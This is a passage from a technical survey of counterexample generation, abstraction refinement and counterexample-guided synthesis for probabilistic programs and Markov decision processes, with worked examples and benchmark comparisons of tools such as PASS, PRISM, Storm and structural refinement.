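| Wireless network, 2 collisions | 96,420 | 121 (not proved minimal) | 78 | 33 (not proved minimal) | over 600 s |

A command set is often much shorter than the corresponding list of states, but for the wired network it contains almost the whole program. The number of states is a poor guide to running time, since the wireless model with one collision has several hundred times as many states as the consensus protocol but takes far less time. The solver found a useful command set in 17 of the 18 test cases and proved it minimal in only eight. These results use extra constraints that help the solver rule out poor choices early. Without them, it proved minimality in four cases.

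The integer program chooses the commands and computes the probabilities together. A later method, which Wimmer and colleagues mention in their conclusion, separates the two steps. A MaxSat solver, which meets all required constraints and as many optional ones as possible, proposes a set of commands, and a model checker computes its failure probability. If that probability is too low to violate the bound, the same is true of every subset of the proposal, so the next proposal must include at least one other command. Wimmer and colleagues report that this method was significantly faster on many benchmarks. Hensel and colleagues write that Storm uses it to return the smallest part of a PRISM program that still violates the bound.

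### Fixing a policy along with the paths

In a Markov decision process, a set of failing paths is a counterexample only if a single policy can produce all of them. In the retry system with the additional gentle action, for example, the original action fails immediately with probability 0.2 and the gentle action with probability 0.1. These probabilities add up to 0.3, but no policy fails on the first attempt with probability above 0.2, because a policy can't take both actions at once.

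If a requirement must hold under every policy, a counterexample consists of one bad policy and enough of its failing behaviour to exceed the bound. Andrés and colleagues choose the policy with the highest failure probability. This policy can always be memoryless, so applying it produces an ordinary Markov chain. For the retry system, it always takes the gentle action and fails with probability 0.5. A counterexample to an upper bound of 0.45 needs eleven paths, or just the state s with the gentle action.

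The policy with the highest probability of failure does not always give the smallest subsystem. Suppose one action causes a failure directly with probability 0.4, while another leads through five further states and causes a failure with probability 0.6. Both exceed a bound of 0.3, but the direct action needs only one state to do so. Wimmer and colleagues therefore use the integer program to select the policy and the subsystem together.

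This freedom introduces a new source of error. If two states each have an action that leads to the other with certainty, a policy can alternate between them forever. The inequalities then require only that each state's failure probability be at most the other's, so the solver could set both to 1 even though the system never fails. To prevent this, the program gives each such state a rank and allows an action only if at least one possible next state has a higher rank, so following the rising ranks always leads out of the cycle.

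In a design task, the designer usually chooses the policy, so the requirement is that at least one policy keeps the failure probability low. To refute this, a counterexample has to show that every policy fails too often, so it must keep all the actions in each of its states. According to Funke and colleagues, nobody had considered subsystems of this kind before. Their certificates require the inequality to hold for every action. In the retry system, z(s) = 0.38 proves that no policy meets the bound "at most 0.36", because the original action gives 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.38 = 0.39 and the gentle one gives 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.38 = 0.404, both above 0.38.

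Proving the bound for every policy can require a much larger subsystem than proving it for one. In a small demonstration model with two branches and a threshold of 0.3 on the probability of reaching the target, SWITSS needed only one branch to show that some policy meets the threshold, but it needed every state to show that all policies do.

### Lower bounds and expected costs

A counterexample to a lower bound must instead contain runs that never reach the goal, with a total probability above one minus the bound. For example, the retry chain ends safely with probability 0.6, so it violates "ends safely with probability at least 0.7". The first three failing paths prove this, because their total probability is 0.35, which is above 0.3. A list of safe runs with a total probability of 0.6 wouldn't prove it, because the list might leave out other safe runs.

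Those paths count only if the system cannot recover after a failure, so the counterexample must also include the failure state and show that no transition leads out of it. Larger systems may have a trap instead of a single failure state. A trap is a set of states that contains no goal and that the system can't leave. The tool finds the traps, then treats them as the target of an upper-bound requirement. Every state and transition of a trap matters, because an overlooked exit could lead to the goal. Reusing such a counterexample for a similar design is therefore risky, since that design may have an exit that the original lacks.

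A subsystem can show that an upper bound on an expected cost is violated, much as it can for a failure probability. Costs are never negative, so the expected cost within the subsystem is a lower bound on the total. For example, the retry chain makes two attempts on average, which violates "at most 1.5 attempts". The first three attempts contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to that average, and their sum of 1.75 already exceeds 1.5.

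When the bound is on expected cost, the tool should treat a run that leaves the subsystem as reaching the goal at no further cost. Model checkers often define the expected cost of reaching a goal as infinite if the system might never reach it, so if the tool sent these runs to an ordinary sink, the subsystem would appear to violate any finite bound. If the original system can itself get stuck, the expected cost really is infinite, and the counterexample must show a trap and a path into it.

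More recent certificates make this part of the proof explicit. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) covers lower bounds on the highest expected reward any policy can achieve. One version of the certificate contains a value for each state, a policy, two rankings of the states and an adjusted target set. Part of this information identifies the states from which the policy may never reach the target. Another version encodes the policy in the values and rankings instead of listing it separately.

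### When the smallest counterexample costs too much

Finding a counterexample with the fewest paths is relatively easy because the work grows moderately with each additional path, but the list of paths may be enormous. Han and colleagues prove that finding the shortest counterexample is NP-complete if the model also includes rewards.

Finding the smallest critical subsystem is hard even in Markov chains without loops. Suppose a chain picks a random link in a computer network, then one of the two computers at its ends, and every computer leads to failure. Each link and each computer is a state. A link contributes its full failure probability only if the subsystem also contains both of its computers. For suitable sizes, the best possible subsystem is therefore a group of computers all directly linked to one another, together with those links. Deciding whether a network contains such a group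 of a given size is NP-complete.

For command sets, Wimmer and colleagues prove NP-completeness by reduction from a covering problem. The problem is to decide, given a set of 3r elements and a collection of three-element subsets, whether r of the subsets cover all the elements. In the corresponding model, the system picks an element at random and can fail only through a selected subset that contains it. The threshold is high enough that r selected subsets violate the bound only if they cover every element.

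A synthesis loop rarely needs the smallest counterexample. Any critical subsystem is a valid reason to reject a candidate, and unnecessary states only reduce the number of other designs it rules out. For the power manager with two queues, checking one design takes roughly 0.06 seconds, so about 10,000 designs could be checked in the ten minutes spent minimising one counterexample. Minimising for that long saves time only if the smaller counterexample rules out at least that many additional designs. Integer programming solvers often find a good solution early and spend most of their time proving that nothing better exists. For one FireWire model, the solver found the optimal set of 28 commands but had not ruled out a set of 27 by the ten-minute limit.

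Minimising the number of states can also produce a less useful counterexample, because a large subsystem that depends on one open design choice eliminates more designs than a small one that depends on three. SWITSS can minimise the number of labels instead. This changes the result in the demonstration with two branches, where one branch has fewer states but two labels and the other has more states but only one label. If the labels represent open design choices, the larger branch is the better counterexample. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool PAYNT builds counterexamples greedily, using bounds on a whole family of designs, and does not require them to be the smallest possible.

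## Verifying a given probabilistic program by refining an abstraction

The methods in the previous section start from a complete list of a model's states. Many programs have too many states to list, or infinitely many. A file-transfer protocol, for example, has different states for every file length. To verify such a program, a tool can use the CEGAR loop from the second section, which merges states into blocks, checks the smaller model and refines it after each false alarm. Here the program has no holes, and the tool checks whether its failure probability is at most a threshold λ.

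### Probabilistic CEGAR

Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008), in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, combined this loop with predicate abstraction. Their programs consist of commands like PRISM's, but the variables can be unbounded. The loop has five steps:

1. Group the states into blocks according to which predicates they satisfy. If a state in a block can execute a command, the block gets an action that leads to other blocks with the command's probabilities. The blocks and actions form an abstract MDP.
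2. Compute the highest probability with which any policy reaches a bad block. If it is at most λ, the program meets the requirement.
3. Otherwise, take a policy that exceeds λ and list the failing paths of the resulting Markov chain, starting with the most probable.
4. Check each path with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be true. Add up the probabilities of the paths that the program can really follow.
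5. If the sum exceeds λ, report a violation. If it is too low, add predicates and return to step 1.

As in ordinary CEGAR, a proof in step 2 also holds for the program itself. Step 4 cannot simply add the probabilities of all real paths, since two of them may start from different initial states. Suppose one failing path with probability 0.2 requires an even input and another with probability 0.2 requires an odd one. The program then fails with probability 0.2, not 0.4. The tool therefore uses a MAX-SMT solver to find the initial state whose failing paths have the highest total probability.

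Let m be that total and r the abstract probability of the failing paths that the tool has not yet confirmed or ruled out. If m > λ, the violation is real. If m + r ≤ λ, the counterexample is spurious. Otherwise, the tool has to examine more paths to reduce r. In practice, the user sets a limit on the number of spurious paths, and when the tool reaches it, it stops checking and refines the abstraction.

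In a toy example from the paper, a counter i starts at 0 and counts up towards a limit N > 2. The requirement is that the program reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.3. The first abstraction records only whether i = 0, whether i < N and whether the state is bad, and its failure probability is 1. Its most probable failing path has probability 0.81 and reaches N after two increments, which is impossible because N > 2. The other failing paths have a total probability of 0.19, which is below 0.3, so the counterexample is spurious even if they are all real. Interpolation on the impossible path produces the predicate i < N − 1, and the next round proves the requirement.

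Sometimes every path is real but no single initial state allows enough of them. The tool then looks for a predicate that splits the initial block. Hermanns and colleagues point out that this heuristic does not always remove the counterexample.

Their 2008 experiments compared PASS, a tool that implements the loop, with PRISM. On a model of a wireless network, raising one protocol limit from 5 to 6 increased the number of states from 5.2 million to 12.6 million and PRISM's time from 93 to 302 seconds. PASS needed about 34,000 blocks in both cases and took 72 and 88 seconds. With a longer maximum sending time and a different requirement, PRISM ran for more than two hours, while PASS finished in 311 seconds. On a file-transfer protocol that resends lost data, PASS proved one requirement for every file length above 16 in three to five seconds. PRISM could not attempt this because the model is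 infinite.

### When the abstraction adds its own choices

Merging states creates choices that the program does not have. *Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a short C program that sends c messages, where the program's environment sets c to 0, 1 or 2. Each message fails with probability 0.1, and the program stops at the first failure. The probability of failure is highest when c = 2, at 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

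Suppose the abstraction records only whether a message has failed and whether c = 0. After each message, the program subtracts one from c. The abstraction has dropped the exact value of c, so the abstract model must allow both c = 0 and c ≠ 0 after the subtraction. In an abstract MDP, the policy that picks c also picks between these outcomes. The worst policy always picks c ≠ 0, keeps sending until a message fails, and so fails with probability 1. This probability doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the program and how much from merging states.

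*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) proposed treating the abstract model as a two-player game, to separate the choices introduced by abstraction from the program's own choices. In each block, the first player represents the lost detail by picking which of the merged states the system is in, up to differences that the abstraction cannot express. The second player then makes the program's choice by picking one of the actions available in that state.

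Solving the game twice gives an upper and a lower bound on the program's highest failure probability. Both players maximise the probability for the upper bound, while the first player minimises it and the second maximises it for the lower bound. In the message example, the first player can make c zero after one message or never, so the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1. The bounds on the lowest failure probability are both 0, because c can be 0 from the start.

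Without the separation, a single interval would have to cover both the lowest and the highest probability. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) describes the extreme case of a system where the lowest is close to 0 and the highest is close to 1. The interval would then run from almost 0 to almost 1 however precise the abstraction was, so its width could not guide refinement.

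When the two bounds differ, the tool looks for a block in which the first player's choice affects a bound, and refines the abstraction there. In the message program, this is the block just before the subtraction, where the two choices lead to blocks that differ on whether c = 0. For c = 0 to hold after the subtraction, c = 1 must hold before it, so the tool adds c = 1 as a predicate. The bounds become 0.19 and 1. Adding c = 2 next makes both bounds 0.19.

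This approach doesn't need a threshold, because it can narrow the interval until the user is satisfied. If there is a threshold and the lower bound exceeds it, the program violates the requirement, and the tool doesn't have to list paths. In their 2009 tests, Kattenbelt and colleagues stopped refining at a relative error of 0.0001. They checked two network utilities of about 1,000 lines of C each, ping and a TFTP client, which were well beyond what PRISM could handle. The fastest run for each of the six requirements took between 5 and 97 seconds. On one requirement of the file-transfer protocol, their tool used six predicates and took under a second, while PASS used 25 predicates and took about five seconds on a similar machine. The input languages differ, so the comparison is rough.

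Kattenbelt and colleagues' framework is now part of PRISM, which uses it to verify probabilistic timed automata (MDPs extended with clocks). *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Gaiser and Esparza, 2011) extended both the MDP and the game approach to abstractions that do not rely on predicates.

### What must count as a counterexample

Hermanns and colleagues' counterexample, which consists of an initial state and a policy, is sufficient for a plain bound on the probability of reaching a bad state. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) studied what form of counterexample is needed for a larger class of requirements, which can combine several probability bounds or nest one inside another. They examined three candidates and found that each fails for some of these requirements.

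The first candidate for a counterexample is a finite set of paths. As the previous section explained, no such set can refute "below 0.4" if the true value is exactly 0.4. The second is a tree-like model, in which the only loops are simple cycles. Such models are easy to read and sufficient for a large class of requirements without probabilities. However, Chadha and Viswanathan give a four-state Markov chain that reaches its target with certainty and prove that no tree-like model can refute the requirement "below 1" for it, because the refutation needs all of the probability and a tree-like model always loses some.

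The third candidate is a Markov chain, which results from fixing one policy. Consider a requirement that is met if either no policy reaches A with probability above 0.5 or no policy reaches B with probability above 0.5. A counterexample has to show that both alternatives are false. If one action in the initial state leads to A and another leads to B, this takes two policies, which a single Markov chain cannot contain.

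Chadha and Viswanathan therefore define a counterexample as a small MDP that violates the requirement, together with a relation linking each of its states to states of the abstract model. The relation must be a simulation, meaning that for every action in the small MDP, the linked state has an action that is at least as likely to reach the corresponding states. To check the counterexample, the tool tests whether the original system also simulates the small MDP, using only links that agree with the abstract ones. Otherwise, the original system might match the small MDP through states unrelated to the abstract violation.

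Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, and an efficient approximation is unlikely to exist. But refinement only needs a minimal one, which stops violating the requirement if any part is removed. A tool can find a minimal MDP in polynomial time, for example by trying to delete each transition in turn and keeping the deletion if the violation remains. For requirements that use only "at most" bounds, tree-like counterexamples do exist, and Chadha and Viswanathan give a separate procedure that unrolls the minimal MDP step by step.

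### Reading the control flow as an MDP

The approaches so far form blocks of program states and handle probabilities and variable values together. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs*, separate the two. Their running example is a coin-flip program whose input C can be any natural number:

```
X := 0
flip a coin:  heads: C := 0          tails: do nothing
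while C > 0:
    flip a coin:  heads: X := X + 1  tails: do nothing
    C := C − 1
```

The program violates its requirement if X is not 0 at the end. This happens if the first coin shows tails and at least one of the C coins in the loop shows heads, so the probability of a violation is 0.5 · (1 − 2⁻ᶜ). It is 0.25 for C = 1 and 0.375 for C = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as C grows. The aim is to prove that it is at most 0.5 for every C.

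The first step drops the meaning of every statement except the coin flips. This leaves the control-flow graph, with the program's locations as states and its statements as labels. At the top of the loop, "C > 0" and "not C > 0" become two actions that a policy can pick freely, whatever the value of C. The graph is now an MDP with a handful of states, although the program has infinitely many. Its highest probability of reaching the end is an upper bound on the violation probability, because a run has to reach the end to violate the requirement. Li and colleagues call this the structural upper bound. For the coin-flip program it is 1, since a policy can leave the loop at once.

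This bound counts many traces that cannot violate the requirement, and refinement removes them. A trace is a sequence of statements from the start of the graph to its end. Some of the removed traces are harmless, such as one that sets X to 0, sets C to 0 and skips the loop. Others are impossible, such as one that sets C to 0 and then enters the loop.

A coin flip changes no variable by itself, so a verifier for ordinary programs can treat it as an empty statement when examining a trace. Li and colleagues use trace abstraction, which proves one trace safe and then generalises the proof to many others. For the harmless trace, interpolation yields the fact X = 0, which holds from the first statement to the end. Every statement except X := X + 1 preserves this fact, so the proof covers all traces that never increase X after setting it to 0. For the impossible trace, the fact is C ≤ 0. No later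 statement can make C positive again, so the proof covers every trace that enters the loop after C reaches 0.

Removing both families leaves only traces with tails on the first flip and at least one heads in the loop. The tool builds a new control-flow graph that accepts exactly these traces. In this graph, heads on the first flip, which has probability 0.5, leads to a dead end. After tails, a policy can stay in the loop until heads appears, which happens with probability 1. The new bound is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, the lowest bound that holds for every C.

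The general rule behind this example is a theorem about the set of traces that the tool keeps. As long as it contains every violating trace, the smaller graph has the same violation probability as the original program, so its structural upper bound is still valid. If A is the original graph and V accepts the traces to keep, then

violation probability of A = violation probability of min(A ∩ V) ≤ structural upper bound of min(A ∩ V),

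where A ∩ V accepts the traces that both accept, and "min" turns the result into the smallest deterministic graph for those traces.

Earlier work used trace abstraction to bound probabilities. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) attaches probabilities to individual random assignments and adds up the bounds for different causes of failure. For a program that flips two coins and requires heads on both, this sum counts the case of two tails twice and gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, although the true violation probability is 0.75. *ProbTA* (2022) moves random choices into the control flow and introduces MDPs that carry control-flow information.

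### Real violations and inconsistent inputs

If the structural upper bound exceeds the threshold, the tool takes the policy that achieves this bound, lists its traces by decreasing probability and checks them, much as in probabilistic CEGAR. For the coin-flip program and a threshold of 0.3, it can report three violating traces with a total probability of 0.375. All three require C = 2, and they differ in whether heads comes up on both coin flips in the loop, only the first, or only the second.

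Refinement can loop forever when violating traces need different inputs. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and then sets Y according to the input X. After heads, Y is wrong if X = 0, and after tails, it is wrong if X > 0. For any fixed input, the violation probability is 0.5. But in the control-flow MDP, a policy can act as if X were 0 after heads and positive after tails, so the structural upper bound is 1. Refinement cannot remove either trace, because each violates the requirement for some input. With a threshold of 0.75, the loop would keep finding the same spurious counterexample.

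Li and colleagues solve this by splitting the precondition. The tool adds a choice between "X > 0" and "not X > 0" before the coin flip. A policy must now make this choice before the outcome of the flip is known. Any trace that contradicts the choice is impossible, so ordinary refinement removes it, and the bound falls to 0.5. A program with finitely many states has only finitely many possible splits, so the loop is certain to end.

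No algorithm can decide every case for infinite-state programs, but Li and colleagues' optimised version eventually finds every real violation. It always examines the shortest remaining trace, rather than following a policy, and stores the traces that violate the requirement. If the violation probability exceeds the threshold, some finite set of traces proves it, and the tool eventually stores them all. This guarantee does not extend to programs that meet their requirement.

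### How well structural refinement performs

Li and colleagues tested the optimised version on 37 programs with one or more thresholds each, 68 tasks in all. They chose programs with features that are hard for existing tools:

- loops without a limit on the number of iterations;
- loops with more than 100 iterations;
- loops with more than five branches in the body;
- nested loops or several loops in sequence.

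Most programs, including the full benchmark set of one competing tool, came from earlier papers. Li and colleagues kept the original thresholds from that set and added stricter ones. Because they found few nested loops in the literature, they also wrote two variants of the coin-flip program.

The competitors were cegispro2, which searches for an invariant that bounds the probability from every state, and PSI, which computes exact probabilities but only for loops with a fixed limit. With 500 seconds per task on a 2024-generation laptop, structural refinement solved 55 tasks, cegispro2 solved 22 and PSI solved four. Structural refinement timed out on 11 tasks and could not handle two because they need more than natural numbers. It was the fastest tool on 50 tasks, cegispro2 on seven and PSI on two. A selection shows how much the results vary:

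| Program | Threshold | Structural refinement | cegispro2 | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip program | 0.5 | 0.15 s | not applicable | not applicable |
| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 0.6 | 0.69 s | 82.9 s | not applicable |
| Coupon collector | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.54 s | 1.45 s | 491 s |
| Grid, size 100 | 0.93 | 5.1 s | timeout | 12.9 s |
| Birthday problem, size 3 | 0.4 | 17.0 s | timeout | 3.7 s |
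| File transfer, size 200 | 0.0001 | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | timeout |
| File transfer, size 8 billion | 0.001 | timeout | 16.2 s | timeout |

The totals partly reflect the choice of programs. In the paper's tables, cegispro2 was not applicable to 18 of the 68 tasks and PSI to 39. The results therefore show that structural refinement has the advantage of accepting a wider range of programs, but they are less informative about its speed on programs that all three tools accept. On simple loops with a very large number of iterations, cegispro2 was clearly better, because an invariant can cover any number of iterations at once, whereas trace abstraction may have to distinguish them.

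Li and colleagues also describe some of their bounds as very close to the exact values, naming the coupon collector and the grid. This is true of the coupon collector, for which PSI computed an exact value of 1.27 × 10⁻⁹, but for the grid the table lists a threshold of 0.93 and an exact value of 0.5. A better example is a video-encoding routine on unreliable hardware, for which they proved a failure bound of 0.0016, compared with 0.0072 in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*.

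The study left out PASS because its input format is hard to convert to and from ordinary programs. It is therefore an open question how structural refinement compares with probabilistic CEGAR on the same programs.

### Signs that refinement is failing

While the upper bound stays above the threshold and no real violation has been found, the user has to decide whether further rounds are likely to help.

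A bound that stops moving is the most obvious warning, but refinement may still be making progress. Suppose the message program could send up to ten messages. The tool would add the predicates c = 1, c = 2 and so on, and the upper bound would stay at 1 for nine rounds before dropping to the true value, 0.651, in the tenth. Meanwhile, the lower bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.271 and so on, but a tool that computes only upper bounds would not show this progress.

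If neither bound moves, the tool may be refining the wrong part of the program. This happened to Kattenbelt and colleagues with one requirement of the ping program. When the tool always refined the block with the largest gap between its bounds, verification took over an hour because the tool repeatedly picked blocks that no real execution can reach. Choosing the block nearest to the start instead took 87 seconds. Keeping the first rule but checking whether a real path leads to the block took 803 seconds, because the check added predicates of its own.

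A series of similar predicates, such as c = 1, c = 2, c = 3, is a warning sign, as it is for programs without probabilities. Comparing the number of blocks with the number of states shows whether the abstraction is still smaller than the model. For one requirement of the file-transfer protocol, PASS generated 95 predicates and ended with about 10,000 blocks, as many as the model had states. It took 91 seconds, while PRISM checked the full model in 26.

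When the program violates its requirement, harder refutations need more traces. In Li and colleagues' version of the birthday problem without a size limit, the violation probability is 1. Refuting a threshold of 0.5 took 361 traces and 27 seconds, and refuting 0.99 took 43,888 traces and 410 seconds. If the list of violating traces grows fast, trying a lower threshold first can quickly show that the program fails at least that often.

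## Writing a program sketch and pruning it with counterexamples

In the previous section, the tool only had to check a complete program. In a design task, some parts of the program are still open, and a tool can fill them with the CEGIS loop from the second section. Each counterexample is a part of a program that violates a probability bound on its own. Češka, Hensel and colleagues (2019) built the loop around such counterexamples in *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* and, to their knowledge, were the first to apply CEGIS to probabilistic programs.

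### A sketch in the PRISM language

Their sketches are PRISM programs with holes. The condition of a PRISM command is called its guard. The paper's running example, here with comments, has three commands:

```
hole X either { XA is 1 cost 3, 2 }   // first side of the coin
hole Y either { YA is 1, 3 }          // second side of the coin
hole Z either { 1, 2 }                // step size
constraint !(XA && YA);               // not both equal to 1

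module example
  s : [0..3] init 0;                  // current state
  s = 0  -> 0.5: s'=X + 0.5: s'=Y;    // flip the coin
  s = 1  -> s'=s+Z;                   // move up
  s >= 2 -> s'=s;                     // stay
endmodule
```

The variable s starts at 0, and s' stands for its next value. The program moves from 0 to X or Y with equal probability. From 1, it moves up by Z, and it never leaves 2 or 3. The holes X, Y and Z each have two options, and an option can have a name, such as XA, for use in constraints. The constraint forbids X = 1 together with Y = 1, because state 0 would then always lead to state 1. It removes two of the 2³ = 8 combinations, leaving six candidates.

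An option can also have a cost, such as the price of a better antenna. A candidate's cost is the sum of the costs of the options chosen for its holes, and the user can set a budget for it. This cost is separate from the expected costs in a requirement, such as energy use, which depend on how the program runs. In the example, only X = 1 has a cost, so a budget of 2 leaves the four candidates with X = 2.

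A hole can appear in guards as well as outcomes. If it appears in several commands, it has the same value in all of them, so one hole can express a decision that affects many states, such as the power manager's queue capacity.

### Storing the remaining candidates in a formula

The tool doesn't keep a list of the remaining candidates, which could have millions of entries. It keeps a logical formula whose solutions are those candidates. For each hole, an integer variable κ gives the number of the chosen option and a variable w gives its cost. With a budget B, the initial formula for the example is

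1 ≤ κX ≤ 2 ∧ 1 ≤ κY ≤ 2 ∧ 1 ≤ κZ ≤ 2
∧ ¬(κX = 1 ∧ κY = 1)
∧ wX + wY + wZ ≤ B
∧ (κX = 1 → wX = 3) ∧ (κX = 2 → wX = 0) ∧ wY = 0 ∧ wZ = 0.

The first line gives every hole an option, the second is the constraint, and the rest enforces the budget. Since κ counts options, κY = 2 means that Y has its second option, which is 3. The loop then has five steps:

1. An SMT solver looks for a solution of the formula. If there is none, no candidate meets the requirements, and the loop ends.
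2. The tool fills the holes accordingly, builds the Markov chain and model-checks every requirement. If they all hold, it returns this candidate.
3. For each violated requirement, it computes a counterexample, using the MaxSat method from the third section. The counterexample is a set of commands that violates the requirement whatever other commands the program contains.
4. The holes in these commands, with their current values, form a conflict.
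5. The tool adds a clause to the formula that forbids this combination of values, and returns to step 1.

Suppose the program may reach state 3 with probability at most 0.4, the budget is 3, and the solver proposes X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 2. This candidate always reaches state 3, either directly or through state 1. The command for state 0 is a counterexample by itself, because it leads directly to state 3 with probability 0.5. It contains X and Y but not Z, so the conflict is X = 1 and Y = 3, and the new clause is ¬(κX = 1 ∧ κY = 2). The clause removes this candidate and the one that differs from it only in Z.

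A stronger clause that forbids Y = 3 alone would also be valid, because Y = 3 breaks the bound whatever X is. It would remove four of the six candidates. But the tool collects holes from whole commands, and X is in the same command as Y, so it may have to check a candidate with X = 2 and Y = 3 separately. In the worst case, it needs four checks to find the only correct candidate (X = 2, Y = 1, Z = 1), instead of three with the stronger clause.

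### Pruning a family of five states

The same reasoning is easier to follow on states than on commands. Češka and colleagues illustrate it with a family of Markov chains that share five states, 0 to 4, and differ in some of their transitions. Every chain starts in state 0:

- State 0 leads to 1 or to k₂, each with probability 0.5.
- State 1 leads back to 0 with probability 0.1, to k₃ with probability 0.8 and to 4 with probability 0.1.
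- State 2 leads to k₃.
- States 3 and 4 lead only to themselves.

The parameter k₂ can be 2 or 3, and k₃ can be 2 or 4. Formally, the paper makes every destination a parameter, k₀ to k₅, but the other four have only one option each. For example, k₁ is always 1. The family therefore has four candidates, and solving the equations from the first section gives their probabilities:

| Candidate | k₂ | k₃ | Probability of reaching 2 | Probability of reaching 4 |
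|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| r₂ | 2 | 4 | 0.526 | 1 |
| r₃ | 3 | 2 | 0.421 | 0.053 |
| r₄ | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.474 |

The probability of reaching state 2 must be at most 0.4. If the solver proposes r₁ first, the model checker finds a violation. State 0 alone is a critical subsystem because it moves to state 2 with probability 0.5. Only k₁ and k₂ occur on state 0's transitions, so the conflict is k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. Candidate r₂ differs from r₁ only in k₃, so it contains the same conflict, and the tool discards it without building or checking its Markov chain.

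If r₃ comes next, refuting it requires a critical subsystem that contains both state 0 and state 1. The direct route through state 1 has probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, which is just within the bound, and the violation comes from runs that first return from 1 to 0. The resulting conflict includes k₂ and k₃ and removes only r₃. The last candidate, r₄, meets the requirement, so the loop has used three checks for four candidates.

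### Why the loop loses no correct design

For an upper bound, a conflict fixes the value of everything the critical subsystem depends on, so any other candidate with the same values contains an identical subsystem. The rest of that candidate may add failing runs but cannot remove those in the subsystem, so the candidate also breaks the bound. The clause therefore removes only incorrect candidates.

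Each clause also removes at least the candidate just checked, and the number of candidates is finite, so the loop must end. It ends either with a design that has passed every check or with a formula that has no solution, which means that every candidate was removed for a valid reason. The method is therefore sound and complete, provided that the solver and the model checker return correct results. If it finds no design, one may still exist outside the sketch or under different constraints or a different budget.

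Also, no two commands may have guards that are true in the same state. Suppose another candidate had a second command for state 0, leading to state 2. PRISM can resolve this overlap by choosing between the commands at random. The probability of moving directly from 0 to 3 would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the counterexample would no longer violate the bound of 0.4. The tool therefore rejects every candidate with overlapping guards.

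### The lower-bound trap

The argument for upper bounds fails for lower bounds. Suppose the five-state family must reach state 4 with probability above 0.6. The candidate r₁ violates this requirement because it reaches state 4 with probability only 0.053. As the third section explained, a counterexample to a lower bound has to show that the system gets stuck too often. In r₁, state 2 is a trap because k₃ = 2 makes it lead to itself. State 0 moves there with probability 0.5, so the probability of reaching state 4 is at most 0.5.

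If the tool again used only state 0 as the critical subsystem, the conflict would again be k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, and the tool would reject r₂ along with r₁. But in r₂, state 2 leads to the goal, so r₂ reaches state 4 with certainty and is the only candidate that meets the requirement. After correctly rejecting r₃ and r₄, the tool would wrongly report that no valid design exists.

Adding the trap to the critical subsystem fixes this. For r₁, the subsystem becomes {0, 2}, and the conflict now includes k₃ = 2. The conflict no longer matches r₂, so r₂ is not pruned.

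The repaired method can still prune some candidates. In r₄ the trap is state 3, which leads only to itself in every candidate. The subsystem {0, 3} doesn't involve k₃, so its conflict also removes r₃. If a chain has several traps, the tool needs to include only enough of them to account for the violation.

At the program level, the counterexample must include the commands that keep the system in the trap. In the earlier sketch, the command for s ≥ 2 does this. It contains no hole, so adding it to the counterexample does not enlarge the conflict.

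The method supports upper bounds on expected costs, but not lower bounds. A candidate can satisfy an upper bound only if it reaches its target with probability 1, because its expected cost is otherwise infinite by definition. The tool therefore adds reaching the target with probability 1 as a separate requirement, and a candidate that violates it also yields a conflict.

### Finding the best design or all correct ones

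The loop can also search for an optimal design. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis for probabilistic systems*, an extended journal version of the work by Češka, Hensel and colleagues, gives the example of maximising the probability of reaching a target. After the tool finds a correct design with probability 1/3, later candidates must do at least as well. A candidate with probability 1/4 violates this requirement, and its conflict removes other designs that fall short for the same reason. A candidate with probability 3/4 raises the requirement again. When the formula has no solutions left, the best design found so far is optimal.

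Sometimes an engineer wants to find every correct design, for example to decide which configurations of a product are safe to sell. The tool can then also generalize from correct candidates. A candidate that meets the requirement "at most 0.4" violates the opposite requirement, "above 0.4", and a counterexample to the opposite requirement proves that all candidates sharing its conflict meet the original one. With several requirements, a candidate counts as correct only if there is such a proof for each requirement.

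### Results on three case studies

Češka and colleagues tested a prototype in 2019, using the model checker Storm and the SMT solver Z3 on a MacBook (model MF839LL/A). All runs took less than three hours and used less than 8 GB of memory. They set thresholds that no candidate could meet, so the tool had to rule out every candidate, and compared its running time with the time needed to check the candidates one by one.

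The first case study is a power manager. In the second, Intrusion, an attacker tries to infect a target computer through intermediate ones, and each failed attack makes a computer temporarily harder to infect. The sketch leaves parts of the attacker's strategy open, and the aim is a short expected time to infection. In the third, Grid, the goal is a controller with limited memory that reaches a target on a grid in few steps without seeing its exact position.

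| Case study | Holes | Candidates | States per candidate (average) | Threshold as a fraction of the optimum | Speed-up over one-by-one checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 9 | 260,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 100 |
| | | | | 0.95 | 23 |
| Intrusion | 26 | 6.8 million | 500 | 0.7 | 2,200 |
| | | | | 0.8 | 250 |
| | | | | 0.9 | 5 |
| Grid | 6 | 1,800 | 100,000 | 0.98 | 3 |

The optimum is the lowest value that any candidate achieves. Even the best candidate exceeds a threshold of 0.7 times the optimum by 43%, and one of 0.95 times by about 5%.

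The size of the Markov chains had little influence on the speed-up. When Češka and colleagues artificially enlarged them, both methods slowed by similar factors. The number of candidates did not reliably predict the speed-up either. Intrusion had the most candidates, but its speed-up was larger or smaller than that of power management depending on the threshold.

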